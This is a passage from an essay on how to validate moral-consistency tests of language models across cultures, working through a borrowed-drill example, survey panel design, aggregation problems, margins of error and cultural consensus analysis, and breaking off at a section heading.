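Many features are morally relevant in some stories but not in others. Kilov and colleagues give the day of the week and a person's clothing as examples of facts that people rightly disregard when they find someone injured in the street. But the day matters a great deal when an employer asks an observant Jewish employee to work on a Saturday, and clothing matters when someone attends a funeral. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* treats location and time of day as trivial details. They usually are, but moving a colleague's lunch from noon to nine in the evening changes a story about eating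 in front of someone who is fasting for Ramadan.

Whether two cases should be treated alike also depends on the purpose of the judgment. Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* that two biographies that differ only in gender should count as equivalent in a professional setting, but not on a dating site.

### A worked example

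Suppose a tester has 200 stories in which a man damages something he has borrowed. Each story has two versions. In one, the borrower is a stranger to the owner, and in the other, he is her brother. For each version, a model outputs a verdict on whether he must pay for the damage.

Panel A, from one society, says kinship is irrelevant in all 200 pairs. Panel B, from another, agrees about 160 of them but says kinship is relevant in the other 40, which involve cheap household items. Its members think a sister shouldn't ask her brother to pay for those. The model's verdict changes in 30 pairs, including 12 of the 40 on which the panels disagree.

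| | Pairs | Changed verdicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both panels call kinship irrelevant | 160 | 18 | 11.25% |
| Only Panel A calls kinship irrelevant | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All pairs | 200 | 30 | 15% |

A tester who consulted only Panel A would report an inconsistency rate of 15%, compared with 11.25% on the pairs where the panels agree. Although the rates differ by only 3.75 percentage points, 12 of the 30 changes the tester flagged (40%) concern a contested feature. If the developer trained the model to remove all 30, it would also train the model to reject Panel B's view.

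The choice of panel can also affect which model looks more consistent. Suppose a second model changes its verdict in 24 pairs, all of them among the 160 agreed pairs. Its rate on Panel A's test is 12%, so it seems more consistent than the first model. On the agreed pairs alone, its rate is 15%, and it is less consistent than the first model.

Panel A's test can also pass a model that Panel B would criticise. The model gave the brother and the stranger the same verdict in 28 of the 40 contested pairs, and Panel A counts each of these as a success. Panel B might think the model missed something in many of them, though not where kinship mattered too little to change the verdict.

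### When a contested change is defensible

Panel B's disagreement doesn't show that all 12 changes are defensible. The tester can start by asking the model, separately from the stories, whether kinship should affect who pays. Suppose that in 5 of the 12 cases, the model's answer is that kinship should be ignored. Those 5 are still inconsistencies, whatever Panel B thinks, because the changes contradict the model's own answers. The other 7 might be defensible.

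The change must also go in the direction that Panel B's principle requires, which is to excuse the brother. If the model excuses the stranger and makes the brother pay, both panels would object, though for different reasons. The tester needs to write down the expected direction before looking at the results. Otherwise the tester could justify a change in either direction, since it would be easy to find someone who thinks a brother should have been more careful.

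A model that varies its answers between cultures may well do so in the wrong direction. Ng and Kasneci tested whether models' answers ordered countries as the Moral Machine data does, with a separate category for models that distinguished between countries but put them in the wrong order. Across 864 comparisons between pairs of countries, agreement was 0.086 on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match, or roughly 54 pairs in the right order for every 46 in the wrong one. Even though the Moral Machine is an imperfect standard, models that understood these cultural differences should have done much better.

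*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) shows how easily researchers can class a difference as a failure before they know whether anyone would defend it. It sorts differences between a model's moral judgments in different languages into five types of failure, abbreviated FAULT. In one type, the link between moral values and decisions varies between languages and "only partially corresponds" to known cultural patterns. The part that does correspond may not be a failure. Before calling a difference a failure, a tester would need to know whether it comes from translation or from a real difference between communities. To separate the two, the paper recommends tests written in each language by its own speakers.

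Finally, the change has to recur when the tester repeats both versions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, models gave different verdicts on the same story in 4% to 13% of cases. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, little or no more than repetition alone would. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%, well above the rate for repetition. If a model tells the stranger to pay in nine runs out of ten and the brother in eight, the tester has found no meaningful difference, but if it tells the stranger to pay in all ten runs and the brother in only one, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

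The agreed pairs give a rough idea of how many of the 12 changes have nothing to do with Panel B's principle. The verdict changed in 11.25% of the agreed pairs, for reasons neither panel would accept. At that rate, 4 or 5 of the 40 contested pairs would change for such reasons. The true number could be higher, because *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* found that verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous stories, and stories that divide two panels are likely to be ambiguous.

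Suppose that 2 of the remaining 7 changes go in the wrong direction and another disappears on repetition. The model then has 4 defensible differences and 26 inconsistencies, an inconsistency rate of 13%. Panel A's test overstated this rate by two percentage points, and a third of the contested changes it counted as inconsistencies reflect a view that Panel B could defend.

A judgment can recur and still be mistaken, since a model can be reliably wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a small model that researchers at Google DeepMind trained to argue well about moral dilemmas. When they reversed the order of the options, the model changed its verdict in 14.3% of difficult cases before training and 6.6% after. But its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it was about as likely as before to side with whoever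 was telling the story. The order of the options is clearly an irrelevant feature, yet responding to it more consistently didn't improve the model's judgment.

### The opposite error

A tester who worries about excluding other cultures' views may excuse real bias. Suppose the model makes the borrower pay if he is a foreigner but not if he is local. Some people in almost any society would approve. If their approval were enough to make nationality a contested feature, the tester would have to set aside the cases the test was meant to catch.

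Only 13% of the Irvine students thought that a victim's race should count, but a panel of nine people drawn at random from such a group would have about a 71% chance (1 − 0.87⁹) of including at least one who thought so. A tester who exempted every feature that even one panel member called relevant would usually end up with no test for racial bias.

Dorner and colleagues mention a rule at the other extreme, which requires equal treatment whenever at least one person thinks it necessary. This would protect people from discrimination, but it would also forbid nearly every contested difference. The Irvine students were almost evenly split on closeness to the victim, so a panel of nine of them would almost certainly include at least one who demanded equal treatment (a 99.6% chance). Either rule largely determines the result in advance.

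Checking whether a model's verdicts are repeatable and change in the expected direction doesn't help here. A model that always makes foreigners pay more is consistent, and its verdicts change in the direction a prejudiced panel would want. The safeguard has to be the requirement that informed people hold the principle and can give reasons for it.

In practice, that means asking panel members for their reasons and then stating the relevant facts in the case. If they say foreigners are careless with other people's tools, the tester can add to both versions that the man took good care of the drill and it broke anyway. If they then treat the two men alike, their earlier view doesn't justify a model that treats the men differently after reading the same facts. The tester should apply the same check to Panel B, whose members may excuse the brother only because they assume he will make it up to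 his sister later.

Some people will still want the foreigner to pay more after the facts are fixed, and some of them will have a reason, such as a belief that a community owes more to its own members. A model's verdict that matches theirs would be defensible here, in the limited sense that it follows from a principle informed people hold. The principle could still be a bad one, or one that a company shouldn't build into a product. Whether a tester should accept the verdict depends on whose judgments ought to set the standard.

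### Has anyone measured the mistake?

No known study has measured how often a panel from one culture flags changes that people from another culture would defend. To do so, researchers would have to give the same paired cases to panels in at least two societies, run a model on those cases, and count the changes that only one panel considers a fault.

The closest work concerns content moderation, where software decides which online comments to remove. Researchers often test this software with pairs of comments that mention different groups, such as Christians and Muslims, and assume that it should treat both comments alike. To check that assumption, Dorner and colleagues took 500 randomly chosen pairs and asked five workers per pair to predict whether Americans would say the two comments deserved equal treatment. Most of the five predicted that they would for 78.8% of the pairs. By the workers'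 judgment, then, the assumption was wrong for more than a fifth of the pairs.

Some of those pairs failed only because the rewriting software had garbled the comments. Others differed in ways that might be morally relevant. Workers often thought a mild taunt became worse when addressed to "you Hindus" instead of "you boys", so a moderator could reasonably treat the two differently.

The same study shows that one person's judgment is unreliable in doubtful cases. The researchers took 500 pairs that one worker had marked as deserving equal treatment but that their software could not classify with confidence, and asked two more workers about each. In 47% of the pairs, both additional workers disagreed with the first. Pairs chosen for being doubtful will produce more disagreement than most, but they are also where contested features are likely to appear. The workers were mostly American, and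 Dorner and colleagues advise against using the workers' answers directly to judge fairness where the stakes are high.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tested whether the answer depends on who is asked by giving 1,000 online workers pairs from the same collection, focusing on those that had caused the most disagreement. Workers' answers differed with their age, politics and education. For workers with only a high school education, the odds of accepting different treatment were 0.79 times those for workers with a degree. If half the graduates accepted different treatment for a pair, about 44% of the high school group would.

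Lerner and colleagues also trained software to predict these judgments, using one group's answers at a time. Its accuracy on a common set of pairs depended on the sex, race or age of the people who had supplied the training answers. So the choice of panel affected the software as well as the survey results, though software trained on one group's answers wasn't consistently better at predicting that group's views.

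These differences are between groups of workers who all answered in English, and the researchers warn against generalising to other languages and cultures. They also chose the most divisive pairs, so the results can't show how common such disagreement is. They did not count how many of a model's changed verdicts one group would have flagged and another would have defended.

Evidence from Arabic speakers suggests that careful people can disagree as sharply as careless ones, so disagreement between panels might not come from careless answers. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated the cultural appropriateness of models' answers on a five-point scale. The researchers examined the 50 items with the most disagreement, each of which had received both the lowest and the highest rating. In almost all cases, both raters had given coherent reasons but had applied different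 criteria. Although they judged whole answers rather than single features, their disagreement means a tester can't assume that Panel B's members will agree with one another about the 40 contested pairs.

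## Whose judgments should validate tests for models used worldwide?

An invariance test needs a list of the features that may legitimately change the verdict on a given case. People agree that the drill's colour doesn't belong on the list but disagree about whether a family tie does, so a company that offers one model in many countries has to decide whose judgments determine the list.

The tester could ask the people who live where the model is used, or a pooled sample of the world. R could also rule out only what every sampled culture considers irrelevant, or start from a minimum of rights that no majority can override. Finally, the tester could hold the model to principles that it or its developer has stated. (Professional ethicists and anti-discrimination law are other possible sources, but the tester would still have to choose whose ethicists or which country's law.)

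One case can serve to compare them. A man has broken Maria's drill through carelessness, and the question is whether he deserves less blame if he is her brother. Suppose surveys in three countries give these invented results:

| Country | Adults | Share who say a brother deserves less blame |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | 70% |
| B | 100 million | 30% |
| C | 50 million | 20% |

### The people where the model is used

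If the local majority decides, R includes family ties in Country A but not in B or C. The test's assumption then matches the views of 140 million people in A, 70 million in B and 40 million in C, or about 71% of the three countries' combined population. No single rule for all three countries could match as many. People who take a model's advice also have to live with neighbours and relatives who judge by local standards. If Maria lives in A and treats her brother like a stranger, she may fall out with the whole family.

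A paper in *Nature* (2026) by Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, gives this approach some support. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, they argue that a clever test can't solve the "problem of pluralism", which is that morality varies across cultures and domains. They suggest that the world may need a "global initiative for the development of culturally specific evaluations of moral competence". By moral competence they mean that a model's answers rest on morally relevant considerations and don't just sound right. They also want testers to substitute many details into each question, some morally relevant and some not. Culturally specific evaluations could let people who know the culture decide which details are relevant.

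But a country's majority doesn't represent everyone in it. In Country B, 30 million people would go easier on the brother, and the test would count their view as a fault. The danger is greater when the feature is membership of a minority. If most people in a country think that stealing from a member of some ethnic group is less serious, a local majority rule puts the victim's ethnicity on R, even though members of that group were surveyed and outvoted, and a model with the same prejudice passes.

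Local standards also cause problems when a case crosses borders. Suppose Maria lives in B and her brother in A, and each asks the model about the drill. The model could tell him that he deserves less blame and tell her that he doesn't, and each answer would be correct by its local standard.

A defender of local standards can reply that the model should go by what users say about themselves rather than where they are. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, call a model steerable if someone can adjust its moral outlook while using it, for example through a prompt. They want models to be steerable within reasonable bounds, although only 13 of the 69 studies they surveyed tested for this. Steering would help Maria, who could explain that her family is lenient with brothers, but her brother could use it too by claiming the same thing, whether or not it was true. Steering also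 doesn't protect the victims of a prejudiced majority, so a local standard needs some outside protection for them.

### A pooled world sample

If R came from a single worldwide sample, the same standard would apply to Maria's question and her brother's, and everyone would have a say in how a model used by everyone is judged. But their answers are hard to combine. If every adult in the three countries counts equally, 51% say that a brother deserves less blame, so family ties go on R. If every country counts equally, the average is 40%, so family ties stay off. Counting adults equally lets A outvote B and C together, while counting countries equally gives a citizen of C four times the influence of a citizen of A. Snoswell and colleagues make the general point that different ways of combining judgments give different results, and that there is no way to choose among them.

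Work by Christian List and Philip Pettit shows that a group's combined judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's judgments are consistent. Suppose three panel members agree that the brother should pay for the drill only if he was careless and careless brothers should pay. The first member accepts both conditions, the second accepts only that he was careless, and the third accepts only that careless brothers should pay. A majority then accepts each condition, but a majority also concludes that he shouldn't pay.

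| | Was he careless? | Should careless brothers pay? | Should he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. A model that matched the majority on every question would also contradict itself, but a tester who scored it against the majority answers would give it full marks.

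Pooling can also hide the range of views. Ng and Kasneci warn of a "tyranny of the mean" in datasets of ethical judgments whose contributors are mostly Western. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments of real-life dilemmas with people's. The models' judgments were close to people's when most people agreed, but when people were divided, the models failed to capture the variety of their judgments and relied on a narrower set of values. A test that rewards agreement with the pooled majority can't detect this failure, and training a model to pass the test might make it worse.

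These problems come from reducing the sample to one answer. A worldwide sample can still show how divided people are and where those on each side live, which is more useful for the drill. A 51% majority that disappears under a different weighting is good evidence only that people disagree about the feature.

### What people prefer and what is right

Even a unanimous panel could be wrong. The philosopher John Harris makes this point about the Moral Machine experiment in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). He reconstructs its argument in four steps and thinks it fails at every one. Researchers first find out which outcomes the public prefers. They then claim that people will accept cars programmed to produce those outcomes, treat citizens' agreement as moral permission, and conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare some people and condemn others.

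The most important point for a validation panel is that agreement doesn't make a moral judgment right. If 70% of people in Country A think a brother deserves less blame, they could still be wrong. If agreement were enough, the tendency of Moral Machine players to save executives ahead of homeless people would make that choice right too.

Awad and colleagues claim less for public opinion than Harris suggests. In their original article, they say that policymakers need not follow it, but that those who gave children no special protection would have to explain why and would face a backlash when a car sacrificed a child. In a 2020 article quoted by Mind Matters (2020), a site critical of the project, they also acknowledge that what people say they prefer often differs from what they do. Harris's worry still has some force, because other researchers have since scored language models by how closely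 they match the players' choices, which treats those preferences as a standard.

A panel's judgments can likewise be evidence that a changed verdict might be defensible, but not that the principle behind it is correct.

Some moral judgments are wrong because of errors that a tester can look for. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) lists ignorance, confusion and bias among these errors. It proposes a multi-step method for building human morality into AI that combines top-down and bottom-up approaches, and uses the allocation of donated kidneys as a test case. In a survey about the drill, a tester might set aside answers from people who had missed that the brother was careless. The remaining answers could still be wrong for other reasons.

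### Only what every sampled culture agrees on

A cautious tester could count a changed verdict as a fault only if every sampled culture considers the altered feature irrelevant. The test would still cover the colour of the drill, but not the family tie, because people in Country A consider it relevant. This rule appeals to anyone who worries about imposing one culture's morals on another, since people in all the sampled cultures can see why each fault counts as one.

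If a test includes only features that every sampled culture agrees on, adding a culture can only shorten the list. One culture in 20 could get nationality dropped, much as one prejudiced member could on a panel of nine. Dropping a feature also leaves developers without guidance on questions that people will still ask the model, such as questions about their brothers if kinship is dropped.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggests looking for agreement on principles rather than individual verdicts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. One approach he considers is what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for reasons drawn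 from their own differing outlooks. Gabriel thinks human rights might have that kind of support. He also considers asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in the world, and combining people's views through a fair form of voting.

Neighbours in A and B may never agree about how much to blame Maria's brother, but they might agree that a model should explain both views and apply the family's own rule if Maria states it. A tester could test this by varying both the rule Maria states and who broke the drill. A model passes if it blames the brother less than a stranger when the family's rule calls for it, and equally otherwise.

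Principles that people would endorse on reflection are harder to measure than opinions they already hold. A tester who relies on such principles has to predict the result of a discussion that mostly hasn't taken place, and may predict that everyone will adopt the tester's own view.

### A minimum that no majority can override

The best protection against a prejudiced majority is to exclude some features from R before consulting anyone. A tester might decide, for example, that a victim's race can never make an assault less serious. A model whose verdict changed with the victim's race would then fail the test, whatever people said in local or worldwide surveys.

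Whether such a rule covers a family tie depends on the harm. If Maria's brother breaks her drill, no basic right is at stake, and the tester can leave the question to other standards. But if he breaks her arm, she has the same right to protection as someone attacked by a stranger, even if most people around her think she should keep quiet because he is family. A model that advised her to report a stranger for this but tolerate it from her brother would fail the test.

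OpenAI sets such limits on versions of its models adapted for particular countries. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says AI should respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values, but calls human safety and human rights "paramount" and rules out enabling persecution or mass surveillance in any deployment. Adapting ChatGPT for a country may change its language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts it presents. These limits concern severe harms, rights and facts, so they leave room for different answers about the drill.

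A list of rights reflects a moral view, and some critics regard human rights as a Western one. Rights are also stated so broadly that people who agree on the wording can disagree about how it applies to a particular case. For example, "equal treatment" might mean blaming a brother as much as a stranger for the same act, or it might mean that people in every family can expect some patience from their relatives.

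Defenders can point out that governments in every region have signed human rights treaties, which gives those rights a wider claim to acceptance than any one company's list. However, a government's signature is weak evidence of what its citizens think. The vagueness is a good reason to keep the minimum short and specific. "A victim's race can't make an assault less serious" is much easier to apply than "treat people equally", and it doesn't apply to the drill example.

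### What developers have written and whom they asked

A tester could use the principles that developers publish for their models as the standard, but these principles are too general to specify R. Their advantage is that a developer can't easily object to being held to its own rules, and the tester doesn't have to claim any moral authority.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the good values the company wants its Claude models to have as genuine care combined with the practical wisdom to apply it in real situations, not as "a fixed set of 'correct' values". It includes "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" in a long list of considerations for the model to weigh, alongside people's autonomy and individual wellbeing. Because Claude talks with so many people, Anthropic also wants it to favour ways of helping them reason that don't lead to "a homogenization of views". A tester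 could not use these passages to determine whether a brother deserves less blame than a stranger.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants models to follow the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. It says that if models instead chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That restraint may suit a product used by people who disagree, but it again makes the answer about the drill depend on context.

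A company that writes the standard also decides which disagreements with it count. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for the process by which an institution turns disputed moral language into a portable principle, a trait label or a score. Training needs some form of this, since nobody can score a model against an unresolved argument. But the company relies on its own judgments when it chooses the prompts, labels and thresholds. If a developer decided that brothers and strangers deserve equal blame and tested its model accordingly, users in Country A would have had no say in that decision.

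Companies have responded to this concern by asking the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the company's Model Spec. The prompts covered principles that people could consider subjective, such as "Uphold fairness". According to a later OpenAI post, participants rated criteria for a model's response from −10 to 10, using positive numbers for things it should do, negative numbers for things it should avoid, and larger numbers in either direction when they cared more. They could also add their own criteria, but other participants did not rate those.

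OpenAI reports that participants largely agreed with the Model Spec and that it made some changes where they disagreed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports 80% agreement, participants originally from more than 50 countries, and a change to the guidelines on political content. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. An earlier pilot, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, also involved about 1,000 people, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

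A thousand people from 50 countries is an average of about 20 per country, so an overall agreement of 80% could easily hide a country where most people disagree. Some may also no longer live in their country of origin. Criteria for a good response are only indirect evidence of what people consider morally relevant. People who want a model to "uphold fairness" may disagree about whether fairness requires patience with a brother or forbids it.

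Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The exercise can't show whether people outside the United States would want the same rules. *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports that the company sought feedback from outside experts for the current constitution.

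### Why a test of coherence needs a panel less

A tester can avoid much of the argument about R by taking R from the model's own answers. If the model answers that a family tie shouldn't reduce blame for careless damage, but repeatedly assigns the brother less blame, it is inconsistent, whatever people in Country A or B think of the verdict.

A test against an outside standard can't take this shortcut, because it relies on the panel to establish that the tie is morally irrelevant. If the panel is unrepresentative, the test's finding is unsupported.

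*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring moral competence through structural conditions, before anyone decides which values a model should have. It objects to scoring models against human answers, as Kilov and colleagues do in their comparison with ethicists, because a single human standard doesn't apply across a world with many moral outlooks.

Coherence tests still need some human judgment, because someone has to interpret the model's principles. If the principle is that families settle such things among themselves, the tester has to decide whether a brother-in-law or a godfather is family, and people in different societies will answer differently. The bigger weakness is that a coherent model can have terrible principles, such as always making foreigners pay more.

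Snoswell and colleagues try to rule out such models without requiring a single right answer. Of the 69 studies in their survey, 52 compared models' judgments with reference answers, usually from people recruited online or experts. They argue that this is the wrong target because, on most complex moral questions, reasonable people disagree. In its place they suggest asking whether a model has the marks of a reasonable agent:

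- its verdicts fall within an acceptable range
- it can justify them with adequate reasons
- it is consistent across morally similar situations
- its mistakes are reasonable ones.

The proposal draws on Rawls's view that people who can't settle the moral truth can still aim to cooperate. Cooperation is easier with someone whose reasons are clear and who sticks to them, even if others would have judged differently. Either verdict on Maria's brother would probably be acceptable on this approach. But a model that excused him because he was family would also have to excuse her sister, unless it could give a reason for treating her differently.

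This shifts the disagreement about relevance without removing it, because people in A and B disagree about whether the brother and the stranger are in "morally similar situations". The tester can decide by the model's stated principle, which makes this a coherence test, or can ask a panel. Someone also has to set the acceptable range, and the rights-based minimum is one way to fix its limits. The model's justifications need checking too, because a model could give a respectable reason that had nothing to do with its verdict, and none of the 69 studies tested for this.

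### Using the standards together

A tester doesn't have to choose one standard for every purpose. If a model's verdict changes when the careless borrower becomes Maria's brother, and the change recurs on repetition, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. **Check the minimum.** If the change denies someone a protected right, as it would if the brother had broken her arm and the model told her to put up with it, count a fault, whatever any panel thinks.
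2. **Check the stated principles.** If the change contradicts the model's own principle, count an inconsistency. If it contradicts a clear rule the developer has published, report that the model broke the rule.
3. **Look for agreement between cultures.** If panels in all the sampled societies consider the family tie irrelevant to this case, count a fault, and name the societies so that readers can see how wide the agreement is.
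4. **Report disagreement.** If the panels differ, as they would in A and B, call the feature contested and give the share of people on each side in each country. Don't add the change to the total of faults.

The developer then has to decide how the model should handle contested features. The model could follow local opinion, ask users about their own families, or give everyone the same answer. None of these choices is neutral, so the developer should publish its choice and reasons. Maria and her brother could then at least find out why the model gave them the same answer or different ones.

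## How should a validation panel across cultures be built and read?

A tester can only learn whether a family tie is a contested feature by asking people in several societies. The result depends on which societies the tester picks, who takes part, and how they understand the question. Even good answers are easy to misread, because the usual statistical check for whether a group shares one set of answers can still pass when people disagree on a quarter of the cases.

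### Choosing societies and people

Countries where it's easy to recruit can be culturally very similar. By Muthukrishna and colleagues' measure of cultural distance, adding Egyptиan respondents would test a consensus among Americans much harder than adding Canadian ones. A tester could start with the country where the model has the most users, then add the country furthest from it. Each later addition would be the country furthest from its closest match already on the panel.

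Cultural distance is only a rough guide to moral disagreement, so the tester should also include societies where earlier research predicts disagreement about the feature being tested. For family ties, Ethiopia and China are good candidates because their respondents' answers were far apart in Cappelen and colleagues' survey about dividing money. For honest mistakes, somewhere like Yasawa would be useful. If panels agree even in societies chosen because they might disagree, their agreement is strong evidence.

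Online platforms are the quickest way to find people within each country, but some of them answer surveys almost as a job. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, in which 40% had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. A local survey firm that visits or telephones people costs more but reaches those who never use such sites. The panel should have a similar mix of ages and schooling in every country, since class made more difference than city among the adults Haidt, Koller and Dias interviewed. In a country as varied as India, it should also cover several regions.

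### Adapting the cases

A story about a family quarrel at Thanksgiving may puzzle people in Seoul, even in perfect Korean. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem by adapting stories to each culture. They had a language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite 345 English stories about high-stakes decisions for Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish speakers. Native speakers then corrected the stories using a checklist. They could, for example, replace Amazon with Naver or Kakao, which are Korean technology companies. They also discarded some stories that made no sense in their culture. The final set, MCLASH, has 1,852 stories, 218 fewer than if all 345 had been kept in all six languages.

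These stories suit their readers better than direct translations would, but they began as English dilemmas, so they leave out any dilemma that troubles people in Malaysia but never occurred to the English writers. Lee and colleagues also use language as a stand-in for culture, which groups Mexico with Spain.

MCLASH can't replace a panel, because its correct answers are based on descriptions of characters rather than on asking people what they think. The model has to judge each story as a given character would. In one story, a fire chief lets his crew keep wood from public trees. The character judging him cares about ethical conduct in public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer to whether the chief deserves punishment is "ambiguous". This tests whether a model can apply a given outlook, not whether Koreans share it.

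Adaptation creates a problem for paired cases too. If the Korean story involves a company car and the American one a cheap drill, a disagreement about the brother may be due to the difference in price. The tester should therefore keep some cases nearly identical everywhere. Writers in each country should write the others, which should be translated for the other panels so that English speakers also judge dilemmas written elsewhere.

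### Asking whether the feature should count

To measure endorsed relevance, the tester has to show panel members both versions and ask about the difference between them. For the drill, the question could be:

*A man borrowed Maria's drill and broke it through carelessness. He can afford to replace it. Should it make any difference to whether he has to pay if he is her brother and not a stranger?*

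- Yes, her brother should be let off more easily.
- Yes, her brother should be held to it more strictly.
- No, it should make no difference.
- I'm not sure.

The question is only about whether he has to pay, because people may think kinship affects blame but not payment. It states the facts that people might otherwise assume. It also includes an option for equal treatment, which the Moral Machine's dilemmas lacked, and separates two opposite ways kinship could count. A second question could ask what most people nearby would say. A large gap between the two answers would suggest that some people are reporting a public norm in one of them.

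Panel members should then explain their answers, so that the tester can see which ones depend on a belief about the facts, such as "he'll fix her roof in the summer". Someone from the panel member's society should help interpret these explanations, since "he is family", for example, may refer to a duty in one place and to affection in another.

### Answers written by AI

People are also more likely to use a chatbot for written reasons than for any other part of a survey. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. Because this counts anyone who had ever done it, the share of AI-written answers in any one survey could be much lower. Rates also vary by platform, with figures published in 2026 ranging from under 10% of responses on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

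Other estimates are higher but harder to interpret. According to CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute found that nearly half of their respondents had copied and pasted answers, though some may have pasted text they had written themselves. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* cites one estimate that AI contributed to up to 45% of survey submissions, and another that contamination of only 3% to 7% can distort results. For a simple percentage, 5% contamination can shift the result by at most five points, less than the sampling error of most panels.

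Heavier contamination could hide a contested feature. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 30% in another think a family tie should make no difference, but a chatbot writes 30% of the answers in both and always gives that answer. The tester would see 79% and 51%, so the gap would shrink from 40 points to 28. The reasons people appear to give would also be misleading. *Generative AI* compared AI-written answers with human answers from before ChatGPT and found that the AI-written ones were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. A panel member's prejudice against foreigners could therefore disappear from the data.

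Researchers don't have a reliable way to catch answers produced by AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, 44 of whom had noticed some AI-produced ones. Most of the 44 judged by writing style, and only five used detection software. About 57% excluded the suspicious answers, while 14% kept them without special treatment. Judging by style could also exclude people who write formally, perhaps because they learned the language at school. Spoken interviews avoid much of the problem. If the tester can't afford to interview everyone, interviewing a random part of each panel would show whether the written answers are very different from spoken ones.

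### How many people to ask

If a share p of a random sample of n people gives an answer, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| People per country | Margin at 80% agreement | Margin at 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±14 points | ±18 points |
| 100 | ±8 points | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±5 points |

If 80% of a 30-person panel agrees, anywhere from two thirds of the country to nearly everyone could agree. Comparisons between countries are even less certain. If one panel splits 80 to 20 and another 60 to 40, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 23 points with 30 people in each panel and 12 points with 100. These margins don't include errors from recruiting people who don't represent the country.

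Suppose a test has 200 pairs and each panel member judges 20 of them. Getting 100 answers per pair takes 1,000 people in each country, or 5,000 for five countries. A study can use fewer people by collecting 30 answers per pair and then asking more people only about the pairs where the result is in doubt. Questions with an obvious answer, such as whether the drill's colour matters, don't need 100 people per country.

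### Cultural consensus analysis

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about local beliefs without knowing the accepted answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed using agreement between respondents to work out whether they share one set of answers, what those answers are, and how well each person knows them.

The method assumes that the group has a single set of correct answers, that people answer independently, and that all the questions are equally hard. Each person has a competence D, which is the chance that they know the group's answer to a question. When they don't know it, they guess. On a two-option question, two people i and j both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, and the rest of the time they match by luck half as often as not. The chance that they match, M, is therefore:

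M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2, which rearranges to 2M − 1 = DᵢDⱼ

Suppose Ana and Ben match on 86% of questions, Ana and Chen on 81.5%, and Ben and Chen on 78%. The formula gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 for the products of each pair's competences. Only competences of 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.7 for Chen fit all three products. The method then estimates the group's answer to each question, giving more weight to people with higher competence.

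Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. They estimated each student's competence from agreement alone, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with scores based on the real answers. The method got 39 of the 40 answers right. It missed the other because most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, and it can't detect an error that most of a group shares.

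A validation panel can use the method to check whether its members share a view, but not to decide whose view to count. Unlike a student who gets a question about a film star wrong, someone who thinks a brother should pay less isn't necessarily ignorant of the right answer. Romney and colleagues limit the method to shared beliefs and say that personal preferences need a different model. They calculate that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle 95% of two-option questions with 99% confidence. But that assumes everyone shares the same answers, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

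Tests in which most of the expected answers are the same can also inflate estimates of competence. If two people each call a feature irrelevant 90% of the time, at random, they will match on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the formula will give each a competence of 0.8 although they share no knowledge. This could easily happen with invariance tests, which consist mostly of features that testers expect to be irrelevant. Romney and colleagues suggest also measuring agreement by covariance, which this kind of bias doesn't affect. The tester should also include plenty of features that are clearly relevant.

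### How two cultures can pass for one

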